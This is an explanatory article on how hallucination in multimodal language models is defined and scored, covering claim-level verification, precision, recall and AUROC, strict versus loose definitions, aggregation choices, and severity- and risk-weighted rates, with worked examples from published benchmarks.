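# Hallucination metrics for multimodal language models: scoring unsupported content in text, images and audio

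## What a hallucination score compares

A multimodal language model works with images, video or sound as well as text. Like other language models, it sometimes produces content that its input does not support. For example, a caption may mention a cat that is not in the photo, or a transcript may contain a sentence nobody spoke. Researchers call such content a hallucination. A hallucination score measures how much hallucinated content an output, or a set of outputs, contains.

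Hallucination measurement began with image captions. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, which counts the objects that machine-written captions mention but the photos do not show. Researchers have since extended the idea to video and audio, and to models that generate images, video and audio.

### What goes in and what comes out

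In *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book on models that combine vision and language, Vo (2026) divides these models into three parts. A visual encoder turns the picture into a sequence of lists of numbers, often one list for each square of, say, 16 by 16 pixels. A language model handles the text. A third component lets the language model use the encoder's output while it writes. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing the probability of each possible next token from the picture and everything it has already written.

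Hallucinations can arise when the words a model has already written make other words that often appear with them more likely, whether or not the picture shows what those words describe. In tests by Rohrbach and colleagues, one model wrote "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a photo with no fork. A second model, which predicted the next word from the preceding words alone, also ranked "fork" first. A third, which used only the image, proposed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. Captioning models that hallucinated more tended to make errors like "fork", where the preceding words made the wrong word likely.

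Current systems differ in what they output. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a short factual summary of the model, lists text, images, audio and video as inputs and only text as output. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) lists the same inputs, but the output is video with sound. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes one model that takes in all four and can also speak.

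*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a detection method with its own test set, divides tasks by direction, which is the useful division for scoring. In a comprehension task, the model receives an image, a video or a recording and produces text, such as a caption or an answer. In a generation task, it receives text and produces one of those three media. With three media in each direction, there are six tasks.

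The evidence used to check a model's output depends on whether the model interprets media or generates it. In comprehension, a scorer checks a few sentences against a detailed image or audio recording. In generation, the evidence is only a short prompt, and the scorer has to check an image full of details that the prompt never mentions.

Some uses, such as live speech, fit neither group. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) presents models that take in audio and produce audio. Yang and colleagues exclude pairings in which neither side is text, though a scorer could transcribe a spoken reply and treat it as text.

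A model may also fail to return the right kind of output. In *Modality Maturity Index*, Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026) wrote 893 requests for particular kinds of output, such as a spoken walk through an omelette recipe, and scored five models on whether they returned the right kinds. The best model scored 34.9 out of 100, and most of the models returned text instead. A video that was never made contains no invented content, so a useless system can still get a low hallucination score.

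### The five parts of a score

Scores that check content against the input share a common form:

1. an input, which serves as the evidence;
2. an output;
3. a way to cut the output into claims, the smallest statements that someone can check on their own;
4. a verifier, meaning the program, model or person that compares each claim with the input and gives a verdict;
5. a rule that turns the verdicts into a number.

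Take a photo of a dog on a red sofa, with no other animal in sight. That is the input. The output is the caption "a dog and a cat on a red sofa". A simple cut yields four claims, and a careful verifier returns these verdicts:

| Claim | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| There is a dog | supported |
| There is a cat | unsupported |
| There is a sofa | supported |
| The sofa is red | supported |

The score could be the number of unsupported claims divided by the total number of claims, which gives 1/4, or 25%. It could instead record only whether the caption contains any unsupported claim. Yang and colleagues define a hallucinated output this way, so the whole caption counts as hallucinated.

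The score depends heavily on choices that the final percentage doesn't show. Counting only objects gives three claims (dog, cat, sofa) and a rate of 1/3. Adding the positions "the dog is on the sofa" and "the cat is on the sofa" to the original four claims gives six, two of them unsupported, so the rate is again 1/3. If the sofa had been blue, the objects-only rate would have stayed at 1/3 while the four-claim rate rose to 2/4. If the verifier had mistaken a cushion for a cat in the original photo, the rate would have been zero. Two published rates are comparable only if they use the same way of splitting text into claims, the same verifier and the same rule, on inputs of similar difficulty.

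This procedure does not measure what the caption leaves out. If the image also showed a child next to the dog and the caption did not mention the child, every figure above would stay the same.

In practice, the verifier often checks against a reference instead of the photo, using labels or captions that people made for the photo earlier. Rohrbach and colleagues combined object labels with human captions because captions omit many objects and the labels cover only certain categories ("dining table", for example, but not "coffee table"). With either source alone, their method wrongly counted real objects as invented.

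The same five parts apply to generation, but the third is more complicated. Suppose the prompt is "a dog and a cat on a red sofa" and the model paints a dog alone on a red sofa. Yang and colleagues split the prompt, rather than the picture, into claims and check each one against the picture. The claim about the cat fails, so the rate is again 1/4. But if the model also painted a parrot on the armrest, this method would miss it, because no claim from the prompt mentions a parrot. Strictly, the missing cat is an omission and the parrot is invented content, so a method that splits only the prompt mainly measures whether the model followed instructions.

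### Why older measures do not do this job

Captions, pictures and answers all had established measures before anyone counted hallucinations. These measures can improve while invented content stays or even grows.

Caption scores such as CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE compare a machine's caption with captions that people wrote for the same photo. A wrong word lowers the score, but enough matching words can offset the loss. Rohrbach and colleagues show a photo of a woman on a cell phone. One model's caption added that she was sitting on a bench, though the photo has no bench, and it scored 0.87 on CIDEr. Another model's caption said only that a woman was talking on a cell phone, and it scored 0.54. SPICE also scored the caption with the bench higher, while METEOR scored the accurate caption slightly higher.

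Training a model to raise such a score can make it hallucinate more. Optimising one captioning model directly for CIDEr raised its CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of its captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Training another model to write human-sounding captions lowered its CIDEr score from 100.4 to 79.3 and the share with an invented object from 10.7% to 8.2%.

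Models in the study with better overlap scores generally hallucinated less, but the link was weak for individual captions. The correlation between CIDEr and the absence of invented objects was between about 0.19 and 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match. The study tested small models from 2018 on 80 types of object, but a better captioning model does not remove the weakness, because it comes from comparing one text's wording with another's.

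The usual quality score for generated images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through an image-recognition network and compares the statistics of the two sets; lower is better. *Scene Graph-Guided Generative AI Framework for Synthesizing and Evaluating Industrial Hazard Scenarios* (2025) points out that FID does not take the prompt into account. If a thousand generated images were shuffled among their prompts, the FID would stay the same, even though nearly every image would be paired with the wrong prompt. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) likewise notes that the audio and video versions of this distance describe a whole set of outputs, not how well each one follows its prompt.

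CLIPScore compares the picture with the prompt by turning each into a vector and measuring how closely the two vectors point the same way. This can show whether a picture fits the general theme, but the hazard-scenario paper finds such scores poor at judging spatial relations and interactions between objects. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers who generate medical images still rely mainly on FID and CLIPScore, and that both miss fine-grained hallucinations. In one of the survey's examples, the task called for a chest X-ray and the model produced an abdominal one, which can look entirely realistic.

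A model can answer many questions about a picture correctly without seeing it, so answer accuracy does not show whether the model used the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six widely used benchmarks without the images or videos, and without mentioning that these were missing. The models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, some of that would come from chance, but on a chest X-ray benchmark the wording of the questions also gave away many of the answers. The researchers trained a small text-only model on that benchmark's questions, and on held-out questions it beat both the leading multimodal models and radiologists, outscoring the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

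The models in the study confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average on a separate set of questions with the images removed. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage and reserve "hallucination" for invented detail about an input that exists. The broader definition used here counts both as hallucinations, since no input supports either.

A model can become more accurate while using the image less. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared a general model with a version trained further on medical image questions, with a reward for correct answers. Each model answered 400 questions twice, once with the right image and once with a different image from the same benchmark. The extra training raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%, but the share of answers that changed with the image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. The accuracy gain is nine questions and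 could be chance, but the fall in sensitivity to the image is about 34 questions, which is harder to dismiss. An unchanged answer is not always a fault, since two scans may both show a normal liver.

*Seeing without Looking* (2026) provides weaker evidence from POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Randomly removing 75% of the image tokens barely changed accuracy. The remaining quarter may well show enough to answer such coarse questions, so the result is better evidence of how little visual detail POPE requires than of whether models use the image.

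### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Checking claims one by one moves the problem to the verifier, which makes mistakes of its own. To measure them, researchers have people judge the same claims and treat the human verdicts as correct. Suppose people find 20 unsupported claims among 100, and an automatic verifier flags 25:

| | People: unsupported | People: supported | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
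| Verifier flags it | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Verifier passes it | 5 | 70 | 75 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 15/25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier flags, here 15/20, or 0.75. Flagging almost everything can raise recall at the expense of precision, and flagging almost nothing can do the reverse. F1, here 0.67, is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and stays low if either one is low.

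The verifier in the table has an accuracy of 85%, but a verifier that never flags anything would score 80% on the same claims. For this reason, Yang and colleagues rely mainly on macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for unsupported and supported claims. The verifier in the table scores 0.67 on unsupported claims and 0.90 on supported ones, for a macro F1 of 0.78. The one that never flags anything scores 0 and 0.89, for a macro F1 of 0.44.

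The table also shows how verifier errors affect the hallucination rate. The true rate is 20%, but the verifier's verdicts give 25%. With five false alarms instead of ten, they would have given exactly 20%, even though ten verdicts would still have been wrong. A correct overall rate therefore does not show that the individual verdicts are correct.

Many verifiers give each claim a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, and the user picks the threshold above which a claim is flagged. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures such a verifier without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random unsupported claim gets a higher suspicion score than a random supported one. If two unsupported claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three supported ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the unsupported claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6,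 or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

Unlike AUROC, precision depends on how common hallucinations are. The verifier in the table catches 75% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 12.5% of supported ones. If a better model produces 1,000 claims and only 20 are unsupported, the verifier will flag 15 of those along with about 122 supported ones. Its precision drops from 0.60 to about 0.11, even though it distinguishes unsupported claims from supported ones just as well as before.

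## What counts as unsupported

Precision and recall are calculated on the assumption that the human verdicts are correct, but people need a rule for reaching those verdicts. Suppose a caption for the photo of the dog on the red sofa reads "A dog waits on a red sofa for its owner to come home". The photo clearly shows the dog, the sofa and the colour, but it neither shows nor rules out that the dog is waiting for anyone. Published definitions differ on whether that last claim is a hallucination.

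### Contradicted and unverifiable claims

An unsupported claim is either contradicted by the input or unverifiable from it. For example, a photo of a dog on a sofa contradicts "the dog is on the floor," but it does not show whether "the dog is waiting for its owner" is true.

Researchers who study automatic summaries call these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with vaccine news. A news text reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, so a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. The same text mentions COVID-19 vaccine trials but not China. If a summary says China has started trials, that claim is an extrinsic hallucination, because a reader can neither confirm nor deny it from the text alone.

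The term "extrinsic hallucination" has at least three meanings in the literature. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) classified hallucinations by where the information came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material in the document, and an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. One system in their study wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" about an article on the London mayoral race. Maynez and colleagues class this error as intrinsic because Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article. Ji and colleagues would class it as extrinsic because the article does not settle whether Khan had ever been mayor. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses "extrinsic" for content with no basis in the model's training data, which nobody can check from the input. A published "extrinsic rate" is therefore hard to interpret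 without knowing which meaning applies.

*HalDec-Bench* (2026), a test set for programs that detect errors in image captions, uses a similar split with plainer names. Its annotators label each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown.

### True, but not in the picture

An output is faithful if it agrees with the input and factual if it agrees with the world. It can be one without the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief*, the input text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful to the input.

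In *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model describing a photo of two footballers. The model wrote that the player on the right wears red and belongs to "the American soccer team Club América". The photo shows that his shirt is white, and a text-recognition tool can read the word "DALLAS" on it. The photo doesn't show that Club América plays in Mexico City, so the checking program needed a web search to find that out.

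Now suppose the model had named the player's real club and the shirt had no lettering. A fan could confirm the claim, but the picture would not show it. Chen, Wang and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if it conflicts with the image or with world knowledge. This claim conflicts with neither, so it would pass, but it would count as unsupported under a score that measures only faithfulness.

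The line between a factuality error and a contradiction of the input is not always clear. In their survey, Chen and colleagues count it as a factuality error when a model mistakes the Louvre's pyramid for the Egyptian ones, or calls lungs with COVID-19 healthy on an X-ray. But in both cases the evidence is in the picture, and the model failed to read it. What an input shows depends on how much the viewer knows, and a radiologist would probably say that the X-ray contradicts the answer.

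Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that anyone reporting a hallucination should specify the source of truth, which part of it was available to the model, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In their opening example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the passage takes precedence over real-world facts, and correct if it doesn't.

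The second item matters especially for video. If a model receives eight frames of a clip but the annotators watch the whole clip, some of the model's errors will concern events that don't appear in those frames.

### What follows from a picture

If a photo shows a woman with both arms in the air, a model can say "Her arms are raised" without interpretation, but "She is celebrating" is an inference, since people also raise their arms to wave or to protest. The inference is much safer if the photo shows her breaking a finishing tape while the crowd cheers.

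Maynez and colleagues do not count content as a hallucination if a reader can infer it from the document. Similarly, the definition used by Yang and colleagues allows any claim "derivable" from the input. Neither rule specifies how much background knowledge the inference may rely on.

In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) had to give annotators a more definite rule, which was to treat any factual claim that the image cannot verify as a hallucination. Their data set, SHEEP, contains 20,000 answers about images in four languages, with the hallucinated words marked. Under this rule, an answer that placed an ordinary beach in Thailand would contain a hallucination if nothing in view identified the country. "A street in Paris" could reasonably pass if the Eiffel Tower were in view, because the tower is specific enough to settle the claim, even though recognising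 it takes general knowledge. On that reading of the rule, the finishing tape and the crowd support "she is celebrating", but raised arms alone do not.

People will still disagree about cases in between. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that some inferences depend on the annotator's background. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of machine-written summaries, has a separate label, "questionable", for content that some people would call a hallucination and others would not.

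### False premises and hedged answers

An error can start in the user's question. One item in SHEEP asks what the black sheep in a photo is doing, and a model answered that it was grazing with its head down. All three annotators marked the black sheep as invented, but they disagreed about how much else to mark. One marked four short phrases, another marked two longer stretches, and the third marked the entire answer.

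When a question contains a false premise, support from "the input" becomes ambiguous. The model received the question as well as the photo, and the question mentions a black sheep. If the question counts as evidence, the sheep is supported. A scorer therefore needs a rule that the photo takes precedence over the question, which is the third item on the list from Liu and colleagues. In their text example, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, "on the east coast, above New York". According to a retrieved document, Freedonia is a fictional country from a 1933 film and has no capital. The model answers "Freedstadt" anyway and adds a population of two million. Liu and colleagues label the capital false because the document takes precedence over the question, and they label the population unknown.

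*Tone Matters* (2026) tests models with questions about details that are missing from an image or illegible. A response passes if it points out the problem, declines to answer or expresses appropriate uncertainty. It fails if it invents a name, a number or an object.

Several rules also exempt hedged statements about things that are there. Mickus and colleagues tell annotators not to mark phrases such as "it looks like", because they want models to express uncertainty. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition on hallucinations in text models, a wrong answer given with hesitation counts as an error but not as a hallucination. Two annotators applied that protocol to 17 models, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each model, where 1 is perfect.

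Liu and colleagues also distinguish "X is likely true" from "X is true". That seems right, but an exemption for hedged claims is easy to exploit. Under the SHEEP rule, a model that began every sentence with "it looks like" would never be counted as hallucinating. A score with this exemption needs a second measure of how often the model commits to an answer.

### Omissions

Most scores don't count omissions, partly because it is hard to say what an output should have included. A photo supports countless true statements, and a caption doesn't need them all, so counting omissions would require a separate judgement about which details matter. Mickus and colleagues say explicitly that they assess whether an answer is correct, not whether it covers everything in the image.

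The annotation method also affects which errors annotators can record. Annotators for *ZINA*, a system that finds and corrects errors in captions, mark errors by clicking on the incorrect words. If a caption leaves out the child next to the dog, they can't mark the omission because there is no word to click on.

The drawback is that a model can get a perfect score by saying very little. Maynez and colleagues point out that if a score measures whether a summary follows from its document, a system could copy the document's first sentence, which always does. They recommend also scoring the summary against a human-written one. Similarly, a model could answer every request about a photo of a dog with "There is a dog".

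Some omissions do count, because they make another claim false. *ZINA*'s guide treats "two red apples" as an error if the picture shows three. "Red apples" would have been fine because it doesn't give a number.

### The strict and the loose definition

Yang and colleagues give the strict definition as a formula. Let x be the input, y the output and G(x) the set of everything derivable from the input. Then:

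Hallucinated(y | x) = 1 if at least one claim in y lies outside G(x), and 0 otherwise.

Contradicted and unverifiable claims both lie outside G(x), so one of either kind is enough.

Sarkar and Das (2025), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, who propose a mathematical score for hallucination, use a looser definition. They imagine three nested sets: all possible outputs, the plausible ones among them, and the verifiably true ones among those. Only an output outside the plausible set is a hallucination. Plausible output that nobody has verified is, in their words, "strictly not hallucination". (An appendix describes the plausible set as captions "grounded in the image", which sounds more like the strict definition and does not fit the main text.)

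The caption "A dog waits on a red sofa for its owner to come home" is hallucinated under the strict definition, because the photo does not show what the dog is waiting for, but not under the loose one, because dogs do wait for their owners.

Plausibility alone is a poor test, however. A fork next to a plate of broccoli is plausible, but if the photo shows no fork, mentioning one is the kind of error researchers first built these scores to catch. Liu and colleagues have a more defensible version of the loose view, in which each claim is true, false or unknown, and only a false claim makes the output a hallucination. Under this definition, the fork counts as a hallucination but the waiting dog does not.

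The best evidence for tolerating unverifiable claims comes from Maynez and colleagues, who had annotators check summaries of 500 BBC articles. Four systems wrote summaries, and the journalists' own served as a comparison. The table gives the share of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word as hallucinated. It uses the study's definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic.

| Written by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
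| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The four systems | 16.9–19.9% | 63.3–71.5% | 73.1–79.3% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

By the strict definition, the journalists hallucinated more often than the best system. Their sentences were presumably true but included facts that the article did not mention. The data set exaggerates this effect because each "summary" was originally the article's opening sentence, and the remaining text did not repeat all its facts. Even so, a score that ranks the journalists behind a 2020 summariser is a poor guide to whose summaries to trust. The journalists do much better than the summariser in the intrinsic column, which mostly excludes added knowledge.

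The best argument for strictness also comes from this study. Maynez and colleagues favour accepting additions that are true, but few of the systems' additions were. Of the best system's summaries with hallucinated content, the annotators unanimously confirmed only about one in nine as factual. Today's models contain far more factual knowledge, so the share is probably higher now. But someone who relies on a caption because they cannot see the photo cannot tell which details the model drew from the photo and which it added. A strict score protects that person and requires no evidence beyond the photo.

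*FaithBench* takes a middle position by calling an addition "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it. An "unwanted" hallucination either contradicts the source or is untrue and can't be inferred from it. This matches how people read, but the verifier must check facts about the world as well as the input.

Whether to count unverifiable claims as unsupported depends on the use. Ji and colleagues report very little tolerance for hallucination in summaries and in text written from data tables, and more in open-ended conversation, where a reply should also be engaging. Evaluators can avoid choosing by recording contradicted and unverifiable claims separately, so that readers can calculate either rate. The waiting-dog caption makes five claims (a dog, a sofa, its colour, the dog's position and the waiting), of which one is unverifiable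 and none is contradicted. The strict rate, which counts both kinds, is 20%, and the loose rate, which counts only contradicted claims, is zero.

Taken literally, the strict definition fails for generated pictures because every picture would contain unsupported content. For example, a prompt for a dog on a sofa does not mention the wallpaper, but something has to appear behind the sofa.

### Types of error

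Researchers also sort hallucinations by what the model got wrong, which helps show what a score can miss. For example, the count that covered only objects missed an error in a sofa's colour.

Yang and colleagues sort errors in all media into four types. Object errors introduce things that are not in the input. Attribute errors misstate a property such as colour, size or timbre (the quality that makes a violin and a flute sound different on the same note). Relation errors misstate how things are related in space, time or cause. Event errors include inventing actions and putting events in the wrong order. In the table below, the fruit, the clocks and the spatial relations come from the survey by Chen and colleagues, and the other examples are made up.

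| Type | Caption of a photo | Picture made from a prompt | Sound clip made from a prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | "peaches" for apples | pears instead of peaches | a cat instead of a dog |
| Attribute | the wrong material, shape and colour for a clock | a triangular clock instead of an oval one | a high yap instead of a deep bark |
| Relation | "to the right of" for something on the left | a computer mouse above a book instead of to its right | a door slam before the bark instead of after it |
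| Event | "the dog is jumping off the sofa" when it is lying still | a man throwing a ball instead of catching it | a door creaking open instead of slamming |

The early door slam could equally go in the last row, because both the relation type and the event type cover the order in which things happen.

*ZINA*'s annotation guide is for captions only and has six types. Annotators select the words that are wrong:

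| Type | Caption | What the picture shows | Words to select |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial relation | "an apple on the table" | the apple is somewhere else | "on" |
| Attribute | "a blue apple" | an apple of another colour | "blue" |
| Object | "a red apple" | a book and no apples | "apple" |
| Number | "two red apples" | three apples | "two" |
| Fact | "Steve Jobs with his family" | Bill Gates | "Steve Jobs" |
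| Text | "a sign that says STOP" | a sign that reads "GO" | "STOP" |

The object, attribute and relation types on the list come from SPICE, a caption metric, and the text and fact types come from an earlier detection framework. In a trial with 200 samples, annotators repeatedly found wrong numbers and bad grammar. The researchers added number as a sixth type but left grammar out, because a grammatical error does not misdescribe the picture.

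Other lists divide the same errors differently. *Hal-Eval* (2024) counts actions as attributes, so it would label the dog supposedly jumping off the sofa an attribute error, while Yang and colleagues would label it an event error. Mickus and colleagues separate things the model invented from things it described wrongly. If a model writes "a red apple" where there is only a book, an annotator could argue for either label, whereas only one *ZINA* label fits. *HalDec-Bench* is more detailed than most, with separate labels for location, direction and illusion.

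Yang and colleagues concede that their four types are coarse. They suggest that errors about video events could be split into wrong order, missing actions and wrong causes, and that audio errors could be split into misjudged timbre and failure to tell overlapping sounds apart.

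## From verdicts on claims to one number

Once every claim has a verdict, the scorer still has to combine the verdicts. Suppose there are N outputs, and output i makes n_i claims, of which u_i are unsupported. Three summary figures are common:

- Claim-level rate = (u_1 + … + u_N) / (n_1 + … + n_N)
- Response-level rate = (number of outputs with u_i ≥ 1) / N
- Average per-response rate = (u_1/n_1 + … + u_N/n_N) / N

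Three captions are enough to pull these figures apart:

| Caption | Claims | Unsupported | Its own rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| B | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0% |

The claim-level rate is 2/25, or 8%. The response-level rate is 1/3, or 33%. The average per-response rate is (50% + 0% + 0%)/3, or 16.7%. A developer could truthfully publish any of these three figures as "the hallucination rate".

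The claim-level rate is the chance that a claim drawn at random from the whole pile is unsupported, so long outputs dominate it. Here caption B supplies 16 of the 25 claims. The average per-response rate gives every caption equal weight, which means that one bad claim in a two-claim caption counts ten times as much as one in a twenty-claim caption. The response-level rate tells a reader how often to expect at least one invention, but treats an output with one the same as an output with ten. (CHAIR, the caption score from 2018, has both a per-object and a per-caption version.)

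The response-level rate also rises with length, even if the share of unsupported claims stays the same. If each claim independently has a probability p of being unsupported, an output with n claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, that is about 10% for 5 claims, 33% for 20 and 64% for 50. In practice, errors tend to cluster, so the increase is probably less steep.

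Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran into this problem on a benchmark of 2,170 image-question pairs. On their response-level measure, GPT-5.1 hallucinated on 25.8% of items and Gemini 3 Pro on 32.2%. On their claim-level measures, the Gemini models seemed not much more prone to invention than the GPT models, and the team attributed the discrepancy to Gemini's longer answers. The response-level measure also misses inventions that annotators did not anticipate, because as printed it flags only answers that match a wrong answer they wrote down in advance.

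### Which verdicts go into the fraction

If an output makes ten claims, and one is contradicted and another is unverifiable, its strict rate is 20% and its loose rate is 10%.

It is not always clear which of these a published score reports. Raza, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *HumaniBench*, tested 15 models on questions about news photos and had a language model give each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 100, where lower is better. The formula in the judge's instructions is:

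Hallucination score = 100 × (unsupported or contradicted claims) / (factual claims in the output)

This gives the ten-claim output a score of 20. But according to the next lines of the instructions, the judge in practice "counts contradictions", which would give 10.

The same instructions define a faithfulness score as the percentage of claims that the source supports. If the judge applied both formulas to the same claims, the two scores would add up to 100. On questions about what is happening in a scene, GPT-4o has a hallucination score of 2.1 and a faithfulness score of 76.5, which add up to only 78.6. The remaining 21 points may be unverifiable claims, which lower faithfulness but don't count as hallucinations in practice. Claims supported by common knowledge also don't count as hallucinations under the instructions, which would lower the total further. The judge may also not have been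 computing fractions at all. Its instructions describe bands of scores in words, and the band from 0 to 9 is "No Hallucination", although an answer with one invented fact among twenty claims would score 5 by the formula.

To combine this score with others, Raza and colleagues subtract the rate from 1 and rescale the result so that the best model in the comparison gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A rescaled score therefore depends on which other models are included. On the multiple-choice questions, Phi-3.5 had a hallucination rate of 6.24%, which rescales to 0.56. Without the two worst models, the same rate would rescale to 0.25. The published totals may come from a different calculation. Applied to the published rates, the formula gives the last-placed model about 7 out of 100 for the group of measures that includes hallucination, but the published figure is 54.8.

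### Severity and risk

Under all of these rates, an invented tumour and a slightly wrong shade of red each count as one error. Zhou and colleagues propose separate weights for claims and test items to distinguish such errors.

Their starting point is an unweighted rate for each response y, the Breakdown Hallucination Rate (BHR). A program splits the response into claims and gives each claim one of four labels: entailed, contradicted, unsupported or unverifiable. Only the middle two count as hallucinated, so "unsupported" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere:

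BHR(y) = (claims labelled contradicted or unsupported) / (all claims in y)

The Structured Hallucination Rate (SHR) has a language model do the splitting and checking, and replaces the yes-or-no count with a severity s between 0 and 1 for each claim:

SHR(y) = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

If caption A's two unsupported claims are an invented cat with severity 0.9 and a slightly wrong sofa colour with severity 0.1, SHR is (0.9 + 0.1)/4, or 25%, while the unweighted rate is 2/4, or 50%. Nine errors as minor as the colour would therefore count as much as one invented cat. The language model sets this ratio through the severity it assigns to each error.

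The second weight reflects how much harm a wrong answer could do. Annotators gave each image-question pair a risk level r from 1 to 5, and any score M can then become a weighted average:

M_risk = (r_1 M_1 + … + r_N M_N) / (r_1 + … + r_N)

For captions A, B and C, the unweighted average was 16.7%. If A has risk level 5 and the others have level 1, the weighted average is 2.5/7, or 36%. If A has level 1 and the others have level 5, the weighted average is 0.5/11, or under 5%.

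The risk level applies to the item, not the claim, so a harmless error about a high-risk scan gets the full weight of 5. Multiplying by severity reduces that weight, but only if the judge identifies the error as harmless. Medical scores are often based on the clinical consequences of each error instead.

The evidence that severity weighting brings scores closer to human judgement is poor. Zhou and colleagues compared their scores with human judgements using kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa was 0.34 for the unweighted claim rate and 0.29 for the severity-weighted one, although their appendix describes the severity-weighted score as agreeing better with people. The two scores also use different tools to extract and check claims, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting. A single overall grade from 0 to 10, given without splitting the answer into claims,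 agreed best, at 0.55. Weighting by risk raised that figure to 0.58 but did not improve any of the other scores. If the human annotators gave one verdict per answer, the overall grade had an advantage because it also applies to the whole answer.

### Errors after a correct answer

A conditional rate counts only the errors a model makes when it has apparently recognised the picture, excluding those that happen because it failed to recognise it.

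*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 9,990 items, using images from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each item has one true statement and two false but culturally plausible ones. For a photo of a khanjar, a traditional dagger, the false statements call it a ceremonial sword used in dances and a hunting knife for outdoor survival. The model sees one statement at a time and answers true or false. To make sure the questions required the image, the researchers discarded those that two models had both answered correctly without it.

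The Counterfactual Hallucination Rate (CFHR) is the share of items on which the model accepts at least one false statement, among the items on which it accepted the true one:

CFHR = (Acc(true) − Acc(all three)) / Acc(true)

Acc(true) is the share of items with a correct answer on the true statement, and Acc(all three) is the share with correct answers on all three statements. If a model accepts the true statement on 90 of 100 items and rejects both false ones on 72 of those 90, its CFHR is (90 − 72)/90, or 20%.

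Mousi and colleagues tested models in English, Modern Standard Arabic and two Arabic dialects, Egyptian and Levantine. The table gives results for plain true-or-false questions, with the dialects averaged. The last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate.

| Model | Language | Accepts the true statement | CFHR | All three right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | English | 93% | 10% | 84% |
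| | Dialects | 88% | 17% | 73% |
| Gemma-3-27B | English | 94% | 19% | 76% |
| | Dialects | 93% | 32% | 63% |
| Fanar-Oryx | English | 94% | 12% | 83% |
| | Dialects | 71% | 15% | 60% |
| AIN | English | 93% | 14% | 80% |
| | Dialects | 97% | 79% | 20% |

AIN, a model trained with a focus on Arabic, did very well on true statements in the dialects, but it also accepted most of the false ones. Its CFHR of 79% is slightly worse than the 75% expected from guessing, since a coin flip would reject both false statements a quarter of the time. The condition doesn't serve its purpose here, because a model that answers "true" to nearly everything hasn't shown that it recognised anything.

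Fanar-Oryx, another Arabic-focused model, errs in the opposite direction, rejecting true statements as well as false ones. It has the lowest CFHR in the dialects, but it gets all three statements right slightly less often than Gemma, whose CFHR is twice as high. Mousi and colleagues therefore warn against reading CFHR without the accuracy on true statements.

CFHR also depends heavily on the prompt. When AIN had to answer first and then justify its answer, its CFHR in the dialects fell from 79% to 43%. When Fanar-Oryx had to reason before answering, its CFHR rose from 15% to 39%. Small differences between models are less reliable, because two people who checked a sample of the statements against the images agreed on about 78% of them.

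### Saying less

Fanar-Oryx's low rate comes from caution, and a captioning model can likewise lower its rate by saying less.

Suppose annotators list ten details that a description of a street scene should convey. One caption makes ten claims, of which eight are on the list and two are invented. Another caption reads "There is a street with a car", which makes two claims, both on the list. The first caption has a hallucination rate of 20% and the second has a rate of zero. But coverage, which some works call recall, is the share of listed details that the output conveys, and it is 80% for the first caption and only 20% for the second.

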